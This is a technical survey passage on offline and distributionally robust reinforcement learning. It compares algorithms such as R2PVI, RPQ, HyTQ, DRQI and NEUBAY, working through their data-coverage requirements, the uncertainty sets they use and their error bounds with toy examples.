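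The penalty's main practical advantage so far is speed. Tang and colleagues' algorithm, R2PVI, has explicit formulas for TV and KL backups, while DRPVI searches for a separate cap in each coordinate. In a test on a simulated option whose price rises or falls by 2% at each of 20 steps, R2PVI took about as long as the non-robust PEVI and less time than DRPVI. In a small linear task with 100 episodes logged by a random policy, it earned less reward than PEVI near the nominal model and more after large shifts. Neither test varied the data coverage.

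### Combining a log with new episodes

In *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024) use a penalty with general function classes. Their offline algorithm, RPQ, alternates between fitting the unknown in the dual formula, as a function of state and action, and the value function, by least squares. It then takes the action with the highest estimated value, without pessimism, so its guarantee requires the data to cover every policy it might return, as in ordinary offline learning. The data must also cover these policies in every model within a certain divergence of $P^0$.

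The second algorithm from Panaganti and colleagues, HyTQ, combines a log with new episodes from the nominal environment $P^0$. In each round it collects data with its current policy, adds them to the log and fits the value function again. According to Panaganti and colleagues, the original log then needs to cover only what the optimal robust policy does in $P^0$.

| Method | Penalty | What the log must cover |
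|---|---|---|
| R2PVI | TV, KL or $\chi^2$ | Coordinates that $\pi^\star$ uses in any model within the divergence limit |
| RPQ | General | What any policy visits in any model within the divergence limit |
| RPQ with a fail state | TV | What any policy visits in $P^0$ |
| HyTQ | TV | What $\pi^\star$ visits in $P^0$ |

HyTQ seems to need so little coverage for two reasons. First, the new episodes serve the same purpose as pessimism, because when the current policy relies on an overestimate, it collects the data that correct it. Second, fail states seem to remove the need to cover the perturbed models, which the new episodes do not cover because they also come from $P^0$. He et al. describe HyTQ as relying on fail states, and the table shows that a fail state already removes the perturbed models from RPQ's requirement.

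### What one can check from the data

None of the coverage coefficients can be computed from a log alone, because they depend on $P^0$ and usually on $\pi^\star$ as well. Suppose 10,000 episodes contain no visit to B. With 95% confidence, the occupancy of B under the data distribution is below about 0.0003. If the worst model reaches B with probability 0.2, the log is consistent with a $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ of 700 and with an infinite one.

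A pessimistic estimate is more useful because, if the penalties are valid, $\hat V_1(\mu)$ is a lower bound on the robust value of the learned policy, regardless of data coverage. The logged data are enough to compute Shi and Chi's penalty, except for an unspecified constant.

Suppose that only the success rates at B are unknown in the running example with $\rho=0.2$. With no records of B, the guaranteed robust value is 0.799, because the algorithm has to treat B as worthless. With ten records of each action at B and an observed success rate of 0.9 for the right one, Hoeffding's inequality raises the guarantee to about 0.89. With 100 records of each, the guarantee is about 0.95, compared with a true robust value of 0.980. Ten records of each action are therefore enough for a practitioner who needs a guarantee of at least 0.85.

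Together with the lower bound, an upper bound on the optimal robust value limits how much better another policy could be. Running the same backups with the penalties added instead of subtracted, as ORBIT does, gives such an upper bound if the error bounds hold for these estimates too. In the example without records of B, the upper bound is 1, so the suboptimality gap is at most 0.201. A wrong choice at B can cause a gap of at most 0.1005.

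For KL sets, a log that misses a rare next state can make the estimate too high even with the penalty. Suppose B has a nominal probability of one in a hundred million, the KL radius is 0.882, and a log of a hundred million episodes contains no visit to B. If the constant in the penalty is 1, the estimate is about 0.995, but a policy that takes the wrong action at B has a true robust value of about 0.964. The practitioner cannot check whether the log meets the theorem's minimum size, because the minimum depends on unknown probabilities in $P^0$. A TV backup is less sensitive to such gaps, since missing a very rare next state hardly changes an average of capped values, but B must still be on the list of possible states.

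The same calculation can guide further data collection. The backward pass produces the worst model for $\hat V$ around the estimate of $P^0$. States lower the guaranteed value most when their penalties are large and the learned policy visits them often in this model. In the example, B is such a state, so new simulator runs should start there.

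## Using robust optimisation to solve an ordinary offline problem

Some methods for the ordinary offline problem, where the policy will run in $P^0$ itself, choose the policy that does best in the worst model of an uncertainty set. The set represents sampling error, so it shrinks as the log grows. These methods need data only on what the ordinary optimal policy visits in $P^0$. This doesn't contradict the need for worst-case coverage, which applies to the robust problem.

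*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiong and Zou, 2024) present two such methods for finite state spaces. Both use the discounted setting, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so the total reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound takes the place of $H$. The log consists of $N$ independent transitions, and $d^b(s,a)$ is the probability that a transition starts from $(s,a)$.

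### A radius that depends on the number of records

The algorithm of Panaganti and colleagues, distributionally robust Q-iteration (DRQI), estimates $\hat P^0$ from counts and puts a TV ball around each estimated next-state distribution. The radius is

$$\rho_{s,a}=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\max\{S,\,2\log(2SA/\delta)\}}{N(s,a)}}\right\},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of records of the pair. Without records the radius is 1, so the ball contains every distribution. (The printed formula appears to make it zero in that case, but the proof uses 1.) The product of these balls, $\hat{\mathcal U}$, contains $P^0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. DRQI then applies the robust backup repeatedly until the values settle.

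The arm from the earlier example can let go of a toy or lower it slowly. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, $\delta=0.05$, and the recorded frequencies match $P^0$. Leaving out the discount for this one backup, letting go is worth $3.1-4\rho_{s,a}$ and lowering the toy slowly is worth $3-3\rho_{s,a}$.

| Records of each action | Radius | Letting go | Slow lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
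| 1,337 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 33,400 | 0.02 | 3.02 | 2.94 |

With 334 records, the backups are the same as in the robust problem with $\rho=0.2$, and the algorithm chooses slow lowering. With more than about 1,337 records, it chooses letting go, which is better in $P^0$. A policy learned this way from a long log therefore has no particular protection against a lighter bin.

The table also shows why the log need not include a knocked-over bin. Under some models in $\hat{\mathcal U}$, the slow arm can knock over the bin, and without records of that state the algorithm may badly underestimate its value. But these models can give the state a probability of at most $\rho_{s,a}$, which goes to zero as records of slow lowering accumulate.

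### The worst case as a penalty

Wang and colleagues show the connection with pessimism by rewriting the backup. Apart from the discount, it is

$$\inf_{p\in\hat{\mathcal U}_{s,a}}pV=\hat P^0_{s,a}V-b(s,a,V),$$

where $b$ is simply the difference between the estimated average and the worst average. For letting go, $b=4\rho_{s,a}$. Fewer records mean a larger ball and a larger penalty, as in pessimistic value iteration, but nobody has to design the penalty separately.

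Each state-action pair has its own ball, so the worst case is easy to compute. The confidence region in P²MPO instead limits an average error over all records. Wang and colleagues point out that optimising over such sets can be NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

Panaganti and colleagues obtain bounds of the same order for Wasserstein, KL and $\chi^2$ sets. For KL, they add one imaginary record of every possible next state before computing the frequencies, because otherwise a rare next state missing from the log would also be missing from every model in the set.

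### Where the proof returns to the true model

Let $\hat V$ be the optimal robust value function for $\hat{\mathcal U}$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that attains it. If $\hat{\mathcal U}$ contains $P^0$, then $\hat V$ cannot exceed the value of $\hat\pi$ in $P^0$, so the suboptimality gap is at most $V^\star-\hat V$. Let $a^\star$ be the action of the ordinary optimal policy in state $s$. Then

$$V^\star(s)-\hat V(s)\le\gamma\Big(P^0_{s,a^\star}V^\star-\inf_{p\in\hat{\mathcal U}_{s,a^\star}}p\hat V\Big).$$

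Adding and subtracting $P^0_{s,a^\star}\hat V$ turns the right-hand side into

$$\gamma P^0_{s,a^\star}\big(V^\star-\hat V\big)+\gamma\Big(P^0_{s,a^\star}\hat V-\inf_{p\in\hat{\mathcal U}_{s,a^\star}}p\hat V\Big).$$

At this point the expectation returns to the single true model: the difference $V^\star-\hat V$ carries over to the next state under $P^0$. The worst model affects only the second term. Both it and $P^0$ are within $\rho_{s,a^\star}$ of $\hat P^0$, so they are within $2\rho_{s,a^\star}$ of each other, and the bracket is at most $2\rho_{s,a^\star}/(1-\gamma)$. Repeating the inequality gives

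$$V^\star(\mu)-V^{\hat\pi,P^0}(\mu)\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^\star,P^0}}\big[\rho_{s,a}\big],$$

where the occupancy now gives step $t$ the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$.

The rest is the usual calculation with $C^\star$. Panaganti and colleagues' method needs on the order of $S^2C^\star/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, up to logarithms. Wang and colleagues use their own TV set and get the same rate with the clipped coefficient. Neither coefficient contains a supremum over models.

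### Why the same step fails for a fixed radius

Adding and subtracting $P^0\hat V$ in the robust problem with fixed $\rho$ would also give an expectation under $P^0$ alone, because $P^0$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)$ and so the average of $\hat V$ under $P^0$ is at least the worst-case average over that set. But the bracket would then include the deliberate perturbation, which is about 0.8 for letting go with $\rho=0.2$, so the bound would never reach zero. The robust recursion instead compares two infima, which cancels the perturbation but leaves an expectation under the worst model for $\hat V$.

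A designer who expects the environment to change can add the two radii. If the estimate $\hat P^0_{s,a}$ is within $\rho_{s,a}$ of the true $P^0_{s,a}$, a TV ball of radius $\rho+\rho_{s,a}$ around the estimate contains the ball of radius $\rho$ around the truth. With this larger ball, letting go is worth 1.5 after 334 records and 2.22 after 33,400, and its value approaches 2.3 instead of 3.1 as the number of records grows. The data must again meet the worst-case coverage requirement.

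| | Set for sampling error | Set with fixed radius |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | Models that could plausibly have produced the log | Environments in which the policy may have to work |
| Size as data grow | For TV, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ | Stays at $\rho$ |
| How the policy is judged | Its value in $P^0$ | Its lowest value in $\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)$ |
| What the log must cover | The ordinary optimal policy in $P^0$ | The optimal robust policy in every model of the set, unless something like a known fail state helps |

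### The price of including the true model

These rates contain $S^2$, one factor of $S$ more than the best ordinary bound, because the uncertainty set has to contain the true next-state distribution. The TV distance between an estimated and a true distribution over $S$ states is typically of order $\sqrt{S/N(s,a)}$, while the error in the average of a single value function has no $\sqrt{S}$ factor.

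*Distributionally Robust Optimization Efficiently Solves Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier version of the second method and gave the rate with only $S$. Panaganti and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the proof, which applied Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for a single average, to the distance between two distributions. The published version has $S^2$.

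Wang and colleagues then remove the extra factor with a different set. It contains every distribution whose $\chi^2$ divergence from $\hat P^0_{s,a}$ is at most

$$R_{s,a}=\frac{48\log\big(4SAN/((1-\gamma)\delta)\big)}{N(s,a)}.$$

When $R_{s,a}$ is small, taking the worst case lowers the expected next-state value by about $\sqrt{R_{s,a}\operatorname{Var}(V)}$, where the variance is over the estimated next states. This resembles the variance-based penalty of Li and colleagues. The rate improves to $SC^\star_{\text{clipped}}/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

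The drawback of the new set is that it need not contain $P^0$. Suppose a dropped toy lands in the bin, worth 4, with probability 0.99, and otherwise ends in a state worth 0. In 37% of logs with 100 drops, every toy lands in the bin. The $\chi^2$ ball then contains only the distribution in which every toy does so, and the backup is 4 although the true average is 3.96. Such errors are small enough for the proof to hold, but $\hat V$ is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in one passage but call $\hat V$ a pessimistic estimate in another.

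The better rate also starts late. The theorem requires $N$ to be at least of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,S\,C^\star_{\text{clipped}}\,(d^b_{\min})^2},$$

where $d^b_{\min}$ is the smallest positive $d^b(s,a)$. For evenly spread data this is only $SA/(1-\gamma)$. If one transition in a million is a throw that $\pi^\star$ never makes, however, then with $S=10$, $C^\star_{\text{clipped}}=5$ and $\gamma=0.95$ it is 400 billion.

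Wang and colleagues describe the $\chi^2$ set as a subset of their TV set, but with their constants, this can fail when there are fewer than about 100 states. In the ten-state example, with $\gamma=0.95$, 100,000 total transitions and 33,400 records of letting go, the $\chi^2$ penalty is 0.26, compared with 0.08 for DRQI.

### Experiments and the linear version

On a 16-square Frozen Lake, Panaganti and colleagues collected data with a policy that took the optimal action half the time and a random one otherwise. DRQI found the optimal policy with about 4,000 samples, while value iteration without pessimism had not converged after 100,000. A method with a variance-based penalty did slightly better than DRQI. When the data covered every state-action pair equally, DRQI beat both penalty methods tested but needed more samples than value iteration without pessimism.

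DRQI used the radius from the formula without tuning, so the experiment tests the actual method. The theorem's bound is far too loose to explain the result, though, because with $\gamma=0.9$ and $C^\star=1$ it falls below the largest possible value only after about 85 million transitions. Wang and colleagues found that their method and a penalty method learned at similar speeds on Frozen Lake and on randomly generated problems. Both papers measured performance in the environment that generated the data, so their results don't measure robustness to a changed environment.

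For linear models, Panaganti and colleagues use a $d$-rectangular set around the estimated factor distributions, with a radius for factor $i$ proportional to $\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{ii}}$, where $\Lambda$ is the feature covariance matrix. The penalty is therefore the same sum over coordinates as in DRPVI, but with an expectation under $P^0$ alone. The sum comes from perturbing the factors separately, and it appears even when the environment cannot change. This can make the ordinary problem harder than necessary. For example, the earlier log of only half-soft toys suits PEVI but fails this method's coverage condition.

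### Two meanings of "robust concentrability"

In the literature on changed environments, robust concentrability means a coefficient such as $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$, which takes a supremum over a fixed set. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) uses the same term for an ordinary offline problem. Its set contains the models consistent with the log, and the paper evaluates the policy in $P^0$.

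They compare errors instead of occupancies. Let $P$ be a candidate model, including its rewards, and let $e_P(s,a)$ be the TV distance between its prediction and the truth at a pair. Their coefficient for a policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi)=\sup_P\frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi,P}}\big[e_P(s,a)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^b}\big[e_P(s,a)^2\big]},$$

with the supremum over the candidate models. A large value means that some candidate predicts the log well but is wrong about what $\pi$ would meet.

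Ni and colleagues' claim that $C(\pi)$ is at most the largest ratio of $d^{\pi,P^0}$ to $d^b$ is false for the definition as printed, because the numerator of $C(\pi)$ uses the occupancy in $P$. Suppose $\pi$ produced the log, so the occupancy ratio is 1. Under $P^0$ the start always leads to G. Under a candidate model $P$, the start leads to B one time in ten, and the model is completely wrong about what happens at B but right about G. Averaged over the two steps, the model's squared error is 0.005 on the log and 0.055 under the occupancy in $P$, a ratio of 11. The claim becomes true if the numerator uses the occupancy in $P^0$, and the error bound behind their theorem also works with that occupancy.

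### Averaging over models instead

The Bayesian alternative replaces the worst candidate by an average. It starts from a posterior, which assigns each model a probability given the log, and looks for the policy with the highest average value over the posterior. The corresponding coefficient is

$$C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi,P}}\big[e_P(s,a)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_P\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^b}\big[e_P(s,a)^2\big]},$$

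where $\mathbb{E}_P$ averages over the posterior. This is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual models, so it never exceeds the largest of them.

$C_{\text{Bayes}}$ can be finite even when $C(\pi)$ is infinite. Suppose one model has posterior probability 0.99 and a squared error of 0.01 both on the log and along the policy's path. A second model, with probability 0.01, has zero error on the log but a squared error of 0.25 along the path. The second model's ratio of path error to log error is infinite, so $C(\pi)$ is infinite, but $C_{\text{Bayes}}=0.0124/0.0099\approx1.25$.

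More data may not solve the problem even when the coefficient is finite. As the log grows, the plausible models fit the recorded pairs better and the denominator shrinks, but no record provides evidence against the second model. If the error of 0.01 falls to 0.0001 and the second model keeps its probability, $C_{\text{Bayes}}$ rises to about 26. The bound of Ni and colleagues on the suboptimality gap is proportional to $\sqrt{C_{\text{Bayes}}/N}$, so a growing coefficient can cancel the benefit of a larger $N$. The bound also requires the data to cover both the Bayesian policy and $\pi^\star$, because an average over models, unlike a pessimistic estimate, can overestimate the value of the selected policy.

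The practical advantage comes from what the agent learns after deployment. Ni and colleagues test a two-action problem in which the recorded action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the other action never appears in the log. The agent makes 100 choices and can remember the results. An agent trained with a large enough penalty always repeats the recorded action. The Bayesian agent tries the unknown action and then settles on the better one. It loses a little reward when the unknown action is worse and gains much more when it is clearly better.

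The earlier example of an unrecorded action that always earns 0 or always earns 1 shows how large this gain can be. If the alternative is a known action worth ½, any policy that cannot adapt loses at least 25 on average over 100 choices. An agent that tries the unknown action once and then keeps the better action loses at most ½ in total. This works only if a bad trial is tolerable and the agent can continue afterwards.

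Ni and colleagues' full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory on simulated runs, often 64 to 512 steps long, from a collection of learned models. Across 33 benchmark datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new best results on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage.
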